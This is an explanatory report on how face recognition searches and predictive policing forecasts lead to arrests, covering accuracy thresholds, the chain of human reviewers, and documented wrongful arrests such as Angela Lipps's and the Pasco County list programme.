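# Human review of algorithmic decisions and wrongful arrests in predictive policing

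## How police algorithms lead to arrests, and who is meant to check them

Predictive policing is the use of statistical software to forecast crime so that police can act before it happens. A place-based forecast identifies the streets and hours in which crime is likely, and commanders use it to direct patrols. A person-based forecast lists or scores named people thought likely to commit a crime or be a victim of one. No law defines the term, as AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Policing* notes, and people now commonly use it for almost any software that directs police to a person.

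Much of that software identifies people or detects possible gunfire and weapons, rather than forecasting crime. A face recognition search compares one image with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones, usually to identify someone filmed during a crime. Gunshot sensors are networks of microphones with software that classifies loud bangs and estimates where they came from. Weapon-detecting cameras apply similar software to video and raise an alert when a shape resembles a gun. A face search can attach the wrong name to a known crime. Forecasts concern crimes that have not happened, so the harm they do takes the form of stops, home visits and arrests that would not otherwise have occurred.

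Nobody has a full count of these tools. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the British rights group Liberty, cites a map of more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales. Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council, for instance, built models that gave adults and children risk scores, using data that included mental health records and free school meals. Seven forces in England and Wales run vans with live face recognition, according to *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026), and the government plans to extend a prototype national forecasting system to the whole country by 2030. The usual US figure is several years old. The ACLU estimated in *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn't Commit* that at least a quarter of the 18,000 US law enforcement agencies had access to face recognition.

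### What a face recognition search returns

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides facial recognition into three parts. A detector finds the face in a picture, straightens it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network converts those pixels into a template, a string of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person and different for photographs of two people. A comparator then gives two templates a similarity score, often on a scale from 0 to 1.

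To search for an unknown suspect, an operator submits a picture (the probe image), and the system scores it against every face in the database and returns a candidate list of the top-scoring faces in ranked order. The operator can set how many faces come back and a threshold, the minimum score for appearing on the list. Without a threshold, the system returns the people who look most like the offender even if he has no photograph in the database, in which case everyone on the list is the wrong person.

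*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of the software behind Britain's Police National Database, shows how much the settings matter. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were among about 180,000 reference images. With no threshold, the right face came first in 3,510 searches. With a threshold of 0.9, searches for people absent from the reference images returned nobody, but the success rate for people who were present fell to 91.9%. At a looser threshold of 0.8, false candidates appeared in 0.04% of searches for absent white subjects and 9.9% of searches for absent Black women.

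Those were mostly good photographs of volunteers. The National Academies report that, with standardised mugshots, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right entry among 12 million people in 99.9% of searches, but that accuracy falls sharply when the subject is not cooperating with the photographer. A frame from a shop's ceiling camera is very different from a mugshot. NIST (2019), the US standards agency, found that in at least 5% of images the correct face often ranked first but with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide.

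A similarity score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the match is correct. Each product has its own scale, for one thing. More important, the chance of a correct match depends on something the two photographs cannot reveal, which is how likely the offender was to be in the database to begin with. Call that likelihood *p*. Let *t* be the share of searches for people in the database that return the right face above the threshold, and *f* the share of searches for absent people that return somebody anyway. The chance that a returned candidate is the right person is then roughly

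*p·t* / (*p·t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

Suppose *t* is 95% and *f* is 10%, close to the laboratory's figure for Black women at the looser threshold. If the police have good reason to think the offender is in the database, and *p* is 90%, a candidate is the right person about 99% of the time. If *p* is 10%, the same software at the same setting is right about 51% of the time. *p* is a base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among the cases examined. An officer looking at a score usually does not know the base rate.

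Searching a larger face recognition database tends to return more lookalikes. The strictest setting that Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) used to choose test images in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* allows one false match per million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 49 million photographs would be expected to return about 49 strangers. The database searched in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, was that size.

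### From output to arrest

In the United States, an officer needs probable cause to arrest someone or obtain a warrant. Probable cause means factual grounds for believing that this particular person committed the offence. An investigative lead may guide an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest. Official guidance treats the results of face recognition searches as leads. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes FBI searches this way, and a model police policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says that a search cannot establish probable cause on its own. The sheriff of Jacksonville, Florida, told reporters that he would probably kick any officer who offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause out of his office, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable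 cause for wrongful arrest*. Police should corroborate a lead with evidence of guilt obtained independently of the algorithm's output before treating it as probable cause.

Defenders of the technology base their case on this arrangement. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, argues that critics who treat face recognition as a single point of failure misunderstand how police are meant to use it, because the search supports an investigation in which human experts make a series of identity judgements. On paper that is right, since a candidate list can pass through as many as six people before an arrest.

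The software operator is the first reviewer, and chooses the probe image and decides which face, if any, to pass on. In the Robert Williams case, the list had 243 faces and the examiner picked the ninth. In Britain, a second officer typically looks at the candidates as well.

The name then goes to a detective, who is in the best position to test it by checking where the person was on the day and whether their height and tattoos match the suspect's. Sometimes the detective does not even know where the name came from. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator gave police in three Maryland counties the name of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother. Police in one county learned that face recognition had produced the name, but those in the other two heard only that someone had "recognized"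 her. The detectives compared the photographs, thought Williams looked like the suspect, and did not check whether she had been in Maryland. She had never been there. Because the software had selected her face for its resemblance to the suspect's, the detectives' comparison did almost nothing to corroborate the match.

A witness at a photo lineup faces the same difficulty with less information. The usual American lineup has six pictures, one of the suspect and five of people known to be innocent. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, had 104 students learn a face and then try to find it in lineups that instead contained its closest lookalike from a database. Participants picked the lookalike 8% of the time when it came from a database of 500 images and 20% of the time when it came from one of about 24,000.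 The percentages will not carry over to real witnesses, because the participants were students who had just spent a few minutes sorting photographs, all of Black men. The increase with database size is still worrying, because police databases are hundreds or thousands of times larger. Indiana now forbids a lineup for a suspect found by face recognition unless police have other evidence against that person.

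Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and in some places they also review warrant requests. They work mainly from the police file and often don't hear from the defence until after the arrest.

The judge who signs the warrant depends even more heavily on what the police choose to write down. Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in Kentucky in 2024 over a bad cheque, showed that he had not been at the bank, and prosecutors dropped the case. He sued the detective. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The court saw good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville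 Beach Complaint* (2026) makes a similar allegation for Robert Dillon, who was accused of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. It alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the probe image and a licence plate search indicating that his vehicles were not in the county around the date of the alleged incident. No court has yet tested those claims.

The arresting officer comes last, and may work for another agency in another state. The officer has little to check beyond whether the person's name matches the name on the warrant. The US Marshals who arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee were acting on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota.

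The checks in this chain are not independent. When the detective, the witness and the judge all rely on the same resemblance, the later checks mostly repeat the first, so they catch fewer errors than independent checks would. Five independent reviewers who each caught half of all errors would together miss only one in 32.

Forecasts and alerts reach officers on the street more directly. A patrol officer receives a map, a list or an alarm and decides on the spot whether to stop someone, normally with no judge involved beforehand. Cushing (2026), in *probable cause*, relays a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. In such a stop, the roadside officer may be the only outside check.

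### What the human check is for

Human review means that a person checks an algorithm's output on a particular case before anyone acts on it. The obvious purpose is to catch errors, and people can help by noticing details that algorithms miss. Face recognition algorithms work on images too small to show skin pores or fine marks, while forensic examiners prefer high-resolution pictures because a mole visible in one photograph and missing from the other can rule a person out. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the man in the picture. But when Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, the volunteers caught only some of the errors, and fewer of those that had survived a strict threshold.

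A reviewer can also add context that the software never had, such as an alibi or a pregnancy. Finally, a reviewer carries responsibility for the decision. Cardoso argues that both decisions and liability must rest with a human because an AI system cannot be held accountable for its errors. A signature can formally serve this last purpose without the other two, since it identifies who is to blame whether or not the signer checked anything.

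An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the algorithm's output, and the override rate is the share of cases in which this happens. The rate means little unless we know how often the tool is wrong. In Germany, staff of the Federal Criminal Police Office checked about 94,000 automatic hits on airline passenger records between August 2018 and March 2019. AlgorithmWatch reports that only 277 were correct, so reviewers had to reject more than 99% of the hits to do the job properly. With a very accurate tool, the right override rate would be close to zero.

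In a rubber-stamp review, a person approves the output without any check that could change it. West Midlands Police came close to this in 2025, when it used Microsoft's Copilot assistant while deciding whether to bar Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match. Copilot's output included a past fixture against West Ham that had never been played, and senior officers repeated inaccurate material from the output to members of Parliament. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. A detective who accepts a match because there is no time to look into an alibi is rubber-stamping, while one who already has the alibi and still trusts the match is showing automation bias, which more time alone may not fix.

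### Three kinds of bad arrest

"Wrongful arrest" can mean arresting someone who did not commit the offence, or arresting someone, guilty or innocent, without lawful grounds. The two often coincide, but not always, and they call for different remedies. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and later admitted that she was the wrong suspect. A federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to the Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

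An arrest can also be hard to defend even when police have the right person and lawful grounds. Officers may arrest someone for a trivial offence that they would never have noticed if a list had not singled that person out. Residents made this complaint about the sheriff's programme in Pasco County, Florida. Checking the facts of the offence will not prevent such an arrest, because the facts are correct, so someone has to ask why the police went to that person's home.

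Most documented arrests of the wrong person involve face recognition searches, not forecasts. Yu and Wessler list 14 in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a figure of at least nine as of March 2026. Neither Osorio nor Jalil Richardson, whom Argueta and colleagues name, is on the list of 14, so at least 16 cases are publicly known. The true number is probably higher, because people may not find out about a search that their warrant never mentioned.

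There is no comparable list of people wrongly arrested because of forecasts, partly because of how forecasts work. DNA or an alibi can prove that a face match was wrong, but no similar evidence can prove that a patrol should have been on another street. An arrest report may also describe what the officer saw without mentioning the map that sent the officer there. The short list of known cases is therefore poor evidence that forecasts do little harm.

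## Wrongful arrests after face recognition searches

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card took tens of thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts in and around Fargo, North Dakota. On 14 July, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, who says she had never been to North Dakota. She spent 163 days in jail. Her lawsuit and a timeline released by the police make it possible to trace how her name passed from one reviewer to the next.

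The search took place in West Fargo, a neighbouring city whose police were investigating a similar fraud. They use Clearview AI, a company that has scraped billions of photographs from the internet, according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. An investigator searched for the face on the suspect's fake card, and the software returned a photograph from Lipps's social media, according to the complaint described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

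The investigator could see only that two portraits looked alike. A fake ID card can carry anyone's face, so even a correct match would have identified only the person in the card's photograph, who may not have been the woman at the bank counter. Cameras had filmed that woman, but West Fargo police did not run a search on her face.

West Fargo police said Lipps had "similar features" to a potential suspect and shared the result with Fargo police at their request. Fargo police built a case on the lead, but West Fargo detectives charged nobody. In a statement quoted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, West Fargo police said they did not have enough evidence against any person of interest.

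Detectives in Fargo assumed that West Fargo had searched for the woman in the footage as well as the face on the card, a mistake that one phone call would have corrected. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), a detective then compared the footage with Lipps's social media accounts and Tennessee driving licence. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that he wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the woman in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Lipps says in her complaint that her build, face and tattoos were different.

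The detective knew that Lipps lived in Tennessee, but nobody from his department contacted her before the arrest. Her lawyers say they have seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. They also say the bank records that later helped her were readily available. Fargo police could have sent their footage earlier to the state's intelligence centre, whose staff are trained in face recognition. The police did so only in March 2026, and the centre identified other potential suspects.

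It is unclear whether the centre was involved in 2025. FindLaw quotes Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, describing the search as "an AI function" run through the centre. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the detective received results from both the centre and West Fargo. Zibolski later said the centre never received the surveillance photos. Both accounts could be true if the centre searched only for the face on the card.

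According to the timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), the police sent their file to the Cass County State's Attorney on 2 June. About four weeks later, prosecutors charged Lipps with eight felonies, and a judge signed the warrant and authorised her extradition. The prosecutor and the judge therefore had reason to ask what evidence placed a woman from another state in Fargo on the days of the frauds. They may not have known how weak the match was. According to the complaint, the detective did not disclose that the match came from the card, or that a face recognition result is only a lead. The State's Attorney did not answer WDAY Radio's questions about the decision to charge her, according to *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*.

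The marshals found Lipps babysitting a neighbour's children and arrested her at gunpoint. She was the person named in the warrant.

A Tennessee jail held Lipps for 108 days, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The face match may not explain all of that time, because Tennessee was also dealing with alleged probation violations in an older, unrelated matter. Lipps's lawyers have seen an email sent on 14 July to notify North Dakota law enforcement of the arrest, but Fargo police say they did not learn she was in custody until 5 December. By then she had spent five weeks in the Cass County jail, unable to pay a $100,000 bond.

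No one checked Lipps's alibi for five months, until her court-appointed lawyer did. Bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and on 12 December he told prosecutors that he had evidence in her favour. A Fargo detective interviewed her a week later. On 23 December the detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

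### Fargo's defence and its new rules

When the case became public in March 2026, Zibolski told WDAY Radio that he did not believe his department had made mistakes. He said face recognition had not been the only basis for the case, but he would not describe the other steps because the investigation was still open. He also pointed out that the State's Attorney and a judge had each found probable cause, and said, "This is the criminal justice system at work."

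That defence relies on the later approvals by the prosecutor and the judge as evidence that the investigation was sound. But if the police file left out where the match came from, their approval could not make up for the omission.

The following week, Zibolski said he had learned that West Fargo had searched only for the face on the card, and he admitted his detectives had overlooked steps. He apologised for any damage to public trust, but not to Lipps, because police still did not know who was involved in the fraud. According to KFGO (2026), he had found no sign of malice and suggested the detectives might have lacked knowledge or failed to cover "all the bases". He also said Fargo's police leadership had not known that West Fargo had its own system. West Fargo had paid Clearview $1,000 for face recognition as early as 2020, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department*.

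Fargo issued a temporary order on 20 March and a formal policy five days later. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a supervisor must approve each search request, and only approved intelligence centres, such as the state's or the FBI's, may run the search. Officers should submit every available image of the person they are looking for. Before a case goes to prosecutors, the detective must review it with a supervisor, who checks that independent evidence supports the identification. A commander must review the department's searches and their outcomes every month.

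These rules would have addressed several failures in the Lipps case. Submitting every image would have put the woman in the footage into the search, and the meeting with a supervisor might have exposed the missing travel check. But the policy lets officers substantiate an identification through "review of open social media accounts", and Fargo's detective had looked at Lipps's social media and still misidentified her. The policy requires officers to record searches in police reports but does not mention applications for arrest warrants, so a judge could still sign a warrant without knowing how the police arrived at a name.

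Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that Fargo had no policy, training or supervision for face recognition at the time, whereas West Fargo limited the tool to trained officers and prohibited arrests based solely on a match. The city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Prosecutors can charge her again. In A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), the interim police chief conceded that the initial investigation "could have been more complete", but he did not clear her.

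### Five more arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. An examiner had picked his face from the candidate list produced by a face recognition search, and police then put his photograph in a lineup. The security contractor who chose it had not seen the theft, only the surveillance video from which the search image was taken. She could say that Williams looked like the man in the video, but the software had already selected him for that resemblance.

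Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was not visibly pregnant. A photo lineup could not reveal this difference because photographs of faces do not show pregnancy, but the detective could have discovered it by visiting Woodruff before requesting a warrant. The officers who came to her door could see that she was pregnant, but they already had a warrant to carry out.

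In the St. Louis case, two men beat a security guard on a railway platform, leaving him with a brain injury. The Washington Post reported that police ran a face recognition search on a blurred video frame of one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask, and then built a case against Christopher Gatlin. They arrested Gatlin in August 2021. The guard could barely remember the attack, so he had little to compare with Gatlin's photograph and could not reliably check the software's result.

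New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler. Face recognition software compares only faces, so its matches do not reflect height or weight. An officer with a physical description of the suspect could have ruled Williams out without any technical knowledge.

In Robert Dillon's case, the investigating officer made some checks but kept the results out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). A man had tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, in November 2023. The manager told the officer that the man was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. When the officer phoned him, Dillon denied everything, said he had never visited the city and described a scar running from his hairline to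 his nose. The officer allegedly answered that he was convinced Dillon was the man.

The complaint says that the judge was told none of this, nor that a search for Dillon's vehicles had found nothing. The application instead cited a "93% match on facial features", a phrase from a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. The sergeant allegedly did not say how many other candidates the face recognition search had returned or how they had scored. The complaint also says that this search probably used photographs an officer had taken with a mobile phone of a computer screen playing the surveillance video. The footage suggested that the suspect had ordered in advance, but police never asked McDonald's for his payment or mobile ordering records, which might have led them to the right man.

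No one then worked on the case for six months. The officer sent his warrant request to prosecutors on 31 July 2024, and a judge signed the warrant the next day. Prosecutors dropped the charge weeks after Dillon's arrest, but it took him nearly a year to get the arrest removed from his record, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

### Why witnesses pick the lookalike

Dillon's file also contained what looked like strong independent evidence. The McDonald's manager picked his photograph out of six and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". But she had been busy that night, had not heard everything the man said to the girl, and viewed the lineup more than two months later. Police never showed the girl any photographs. Even an attentive witness with a fresh memory would have struggled with this lineup, because police had found Dillon through a face recognition search.

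Suppose police suspect a man because his car was near the scene. If he is innocent, there is no particular reason for him to look like the offender. Police put his photograph in a lineup with those of five people who resemble him, called fillers, so a witness who does not recognise anyone has no special reason to choose him. The lineup is a real test because it compares the witness's memory with a suspicion based on separate evidence.

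When a face recognition search produces a suspect, he is in the lineup only because he resembles the offender. Police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers resemble the offender only indirectly, and an innocent suspect is likely to be the closest match in the lineup. A witness's good memory gives him limited protection, because a witness who remembers the offender's face well will also notice which photograph looks most like it.

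Even a confident identification can add little evidence of guilt when the suspect was found by searching a large database. For example, if police think a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 8% of the time, a pick would raise the probability of guilt from 50% to about 88%. The students tested by Argueta and colleagues picked lookalikes at that 8% rate with the smaller database. At their 20% rate for the larger database, the probability would rise only to 75%. If witnesses picked lookalikes from a police database of millions 40% of the time, it would rise only to 60%. The 60% rate for guilty suspects and the 40% rate for lookalikes are illustrations, not measurements.

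The way police present a photo lineup can add to the risk of misidentification. In Dillon's case, a colleague of the investigating officer showed the manager six photographs one at a time and then all six together, which let her compare them with one another instead of with her memory. The warrant application called the procedure "sequential". It also noted that the manager had picked the man returned by the face recognition search, as if each result supported the other.

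More than half of the 15 wrongful arrests known to the ACLU in July 2026 involved a witness who picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. Detroit and Indiana no longer allow an arrest based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Lipps's lawyer, by contrast, has criticised Fargo police for never showing eyewitnesses a photograph of Lipps. A lineup might have been more useful than usual in her case, because the software had matched her to the picture on the card, not to the woman the bank staff had seen.

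### Whether to blame the software or the investigators

Police and companies blame these arrests on bad detective work. Clearview told A&E that its product generates leads and does not make identifications or recommend arrests. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida database named in Dillon's suit, told ABC News that results "are never 'matches'" and that any officer who treated one as probable cause was solely liable. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that both technology and people are at fault in the overwhelming majority of cases.

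The best support for the police reply comes from a Washington Post investigation of January 2025, which examined eight wrongful arrests. Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, gives the results:

| What police did | Cases out of eight |
|---|---|
| Did not check the suspect's alibi | 6 |
| Did not collect key evidence | 5 |
| Ignored the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
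| Ignored contradictory evidence | 2 |

The first two failures are close to rubber-stamp review, while the last two look more like automation bias. Skipped checks were more common than ignored evidence. This is encouraging in one respect, because requiring detectives to check an alibi is easier than changing how much weight they give it. In one case, police ignored DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. Yu and Wessler describe a similar failure in the 2019 arrest of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, where police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results.

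The Post's figures don't show how much of this was due to the software, because it studied eight wrongful arrests without a comparison group of cases that began with an informant or an anonymous tip. Detectives may skip alibi checks just as often in those cases. Some language in police files suggests that the technology did make a difference. Officers described uncorroborated results as a "100% match", or wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified the offender. The Post also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people on the basis of a face recognition match without other evidence, so the practice extends well beyond the eight cases.

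As police say, a competent investigation would have cleared most of these people. West Fargo's refusal to charge Lipps shows that officers can treat a match as a lead rather than proof. But the searches led police to people they would otherwise have had no reason to suspect, and picked faces similar enough to the person in the image to look right to the next person who checked. Jacksonville Beach already had a written rule that results were "strictly investigative leads", but it did not say what corroboration an officer needed and did not prevent Dillon's arrest.

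Those involved also tend to pass responsibility to one another. Clearview says it only supplies leads, West Fargo police say they charged nobody, and Fargo's police chief pointed to the prosecutor and the judge. Each statement may be accurate, but each relies on someone else having checked the match.

### How many cases are known

The most recent count is the ACLU's figure of 15 US cases, in the complaint filed on 13 July 2026. The ACLU listed 14 in April and has since added Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail after a search in a car theft investigation. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had run the search on Dillon, also arrested Richardson. The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit ID Tech reported in November, brings the total to 16. In all of these cases, "wrongful" means that police arrested the wrong person. Some of the lawsuits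 also allege that the police lacked lawful grounds.

Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested after face recognition searches are Black, including seven of the eight in the Post's investigation. One reason is that many algorithms have produced more false matches for Black faces. Another is that police arrest Black people more often for minor offences, so mugshot databases contain more of their photographs and searches are more likely to return one. The known cases are too few to separate the two effects.

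The count also lags behind the arrests. The ACLU's complaint gives both the month of arrest and the month of the first public report for 12 of the cases. Half of them took 11 months or more to become public. Gatlin's took more than three years and Kimberlee Williams's nearly five. Some arrests from 2025 and 2026 are therefore probably still unknown, so a low count for recent months is weak evidence that police have improved.

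The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. At least four of the people on the April list lived far from the crime, which made their innocence relatively easy to prove. Someone who lived nearby and was home alone would not have evidence such as bank records from another state. If that person pleads guilty to get out of jail, the error may never be discovered. Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, told A&E that the known cases are a massive undercount.

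Elsewhere, false matches from live cameras have led police to stop the wrong people. In February 2024, London's Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, after a camera wrongly matched him to a wanted man. In April 2024, police in Aracaju, Brazil, took João Antônio Trindade Bastos out of a football stadium because of a false alert. Officers released both men after checking their identity documents. An officer responding to a live alert can check the person on the spot and find the mistake within minutes, whereas Lipps waited five months. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts and 962 arrests from its live cameras in the year to September 2025, but those totals do not cover searches of stored footage. In India, the risk begins with how police interpret the similarity score. Delhi Police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital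 rights group, in 2022 that they treated a score above 80% as a positive result.

Sixteen wrongful arrests are probably a small number compared with all the face recognition searches American police have run since 2019, but nobody knows the total. Most departments do not have to report their searches, and few keep records of them, according to Lazzaro. Nobody can therefore count the searches that led police to the right person. The wrong candidates whom detectives ruled out after a phone call are also uncounted, since a check that works rarely leads to a lawsuit or a news story. Human review may work better than the known cases suggest, or worse if many wrongful arrests remain undiscovered. Fargo's new monthly audit must list each use of face recognition and the outcome of the case. Such records could show how well human review works if many departments kept and published them.

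## Arrests after forecasts about named people

Fargo police arrested Angela Lipps for another woman's fraud. Robert Jones, by contrast, was the man deputies in Pasco County, Florida, were looking for each of the five times they arrested him between October 2015 and April 2016. They knew his address because his teenage son was on the sheriff's list of people expected to keep committing crimes. With a person-based forecast like that list, police have a name before there is an offence, and there may never be one.

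### How Pasco County chose its list

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, in 2011 and promised to find the people likely to commit crimes and "take them out". *Targeted*, McGrory and Bedi's (2020) investigation for the Tampa Bay Times, found that by 2020 his office had listed almost 1,000 of the county's roughly 500,000 residents, and that at least one in ten of those listed were under 18.

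The list rested on a points system. Under the Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018), a person qualified after at least two arrests for offences such as burglary, vehicle theft or robbery. A computer then scored the person's last three years in the county's records:

| Entry in the records | Points |
|---|---|
| Arrest for a violent crime involving a firearm, or for any homicide, racketeering or human trafficking offence | 5 |
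| Arrest for another serious violent crime, or for burglary or vehicle theft with a firearm or aggravating circumstances | 4 |
| Arrest for burglary or vehicle theft | 3 |
| Arrest for grand theft, lesser violence or most drug offences | 2 |
| Arrest for anything else | 1 |
| Suspicion of an offence worth two points or more, without an arrest | Half the points for an arrest |

Someone arrested three times for burglary and suspected of two more would score 12. Someone arrested once for murder would score 5 and would not qualify, because one arrest was not enough. The office intended this because it wanted to find people who kept offending rather than those with the worst records.

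The score counted arrests whether or not the person was guilty, so people kept the points even when prosecutors dropped the charges. Missing a court date, violating probation, or appearing in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim, also raised the score. Analysts added 10% for active gang members.

The result ranked people without estimating how likely each was to offend. The manual doesn't estimate how many people with a given score went on to offend, and it says that a place on the list "does not guarantee that the individual will reoffend". The office filled the list with the top 100 names, so it would have had 100 "prolific offenders" no matter how little crime there was.

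Every three months, according to McGrory and Bedi, analysts reviewed the computer's pool of people by hand and decided which 100 to list. The manual calls this "individual vetting." It explains the points but not what the analysts were supposed to check.

Human judgement could also add people whom the points system would have left out. Rio Wojtecki was 15 and had been arrested once, for stealing motorised bicycles from carports with a friend. That was not enough to make him a prolific offender, but in September 2019 analysts and commanders put him on their "Top 5" list of supposed key figures in criminal networks. The sheriff's office said he was in a gang, which he and his mother denied. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months. More than once they acknowledged that he was staying out of trouble, but they had no power to override the forecast and said they had to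 keep checking because he was a target.

### From home visits to arrests

The visits were based on focused deterrence, the theory that people will stop offending if police convince them that punishment is certain. Deputies had to see each listed person at least once a quarter. They were to give the person a card listing local services and explain that the alternative to reform was "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution". The manual set a zero-tolerance arrest policy for listed people, which removed officers' usual discretion to let a minor offence go.

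Dispatch logs record more than 12,500 checks between September 2015 and the Times investigation five years later. Former supervisors said commanders wanted a count at the end of every shift, and that deputies who made too few checks could lose their assignments. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the office cited in its policies, called the programme one of the worst combinations of "junk science and bad policing" he had seen.

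Royce Rodgers, a former corporal on one of the programme's dedicated teams, described how a visit could lead to an arrest. If a family would not answer questions, deputies looked for breaches of the county's property code, such as faded mailbox numbers or long grass, which they sometimes measured with a tape. If someone did not pay the resulting fine, a court issued a warrant and deputies could arrest them. "We'd get them one way or another," Rodgers said. He was suing the sheriff's office at the time, which gave him a reason to portray it badly, but internal documents that emerged later support his account. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

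Four residents sued the sheriff in March 2021, represented by the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm. Deputies had arrested two of them, Jones and Tammy Heilman. Neither was on the list, but each had a son who was.

| Person and date of arrest | Accusation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, October 2015, January 2016 and April 2016 | Missing court hearings over property code citations | No conviction; his bond money went towards the fines |
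| Jones, December 2015 | Contributing to the delinquency of a minor, resisting an officer | Prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Jones, March 2016 | Marijuana possession, child neglect | Prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Heilman, September 2016 | Battery on an officer, resisting an officer, giving false information | Guilty pleas to misdemeanour battery, resisting without violence and giving false information |
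| Heilman, September 2018 | Battery on an officer | Guilty plea after 76 days in jail; probation |

Deputies arrested Jones in December after they looked through his window and saw a teenager smoking a cigarette. The boys inside would not come out, and Jones would not make them. Rodgers recalled that deputies arrested the father because they "couldn't get the kids."

Jones says he never received the citations that led to the three warrants. The sheriff's lawyers cited body-camera video from March 2016 in which, they said, he acknowledged receiving some. The video could be relevant to the April arrest, but not to the two before it. The lawyers also said that deputies had a search warrant in March 2016 and that witnesses had described Jones as a regular marijuana smoker. Prosecutors dropped that case a year later because the facts did "not warrant prosecution". By then Jones had moved his family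 out of the county.

Accounts of Heilman's arrest differ. According to *Plaintiffs' Complaint for Damages, Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021), a deputy was asking about her son in September 2016 when she said she would not talk without a lawyer and drove off. Deputies then stopped her over seat belts and pulled her from the car. In the sheriff's version, the deputy had come to arrest her because she had lied the day before, in a burglary investigation, about who paid for her son's motorbike. According to the Tampa Bay Times' *How a Florida Sheriff harasses families* (2020), the deputy told her on the way to jail that he had arrested her because she would not stop to speak with him.

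Two years later, Heilman's screen door hit a deputy. She says she was opening it to let deputies search the house. The sheriff says they had come with a court order to collect one of her children and that she swung the door at them on purpose. Because she was already on probation, she could not get bail, and she took a plea deal to be home for Christmas.

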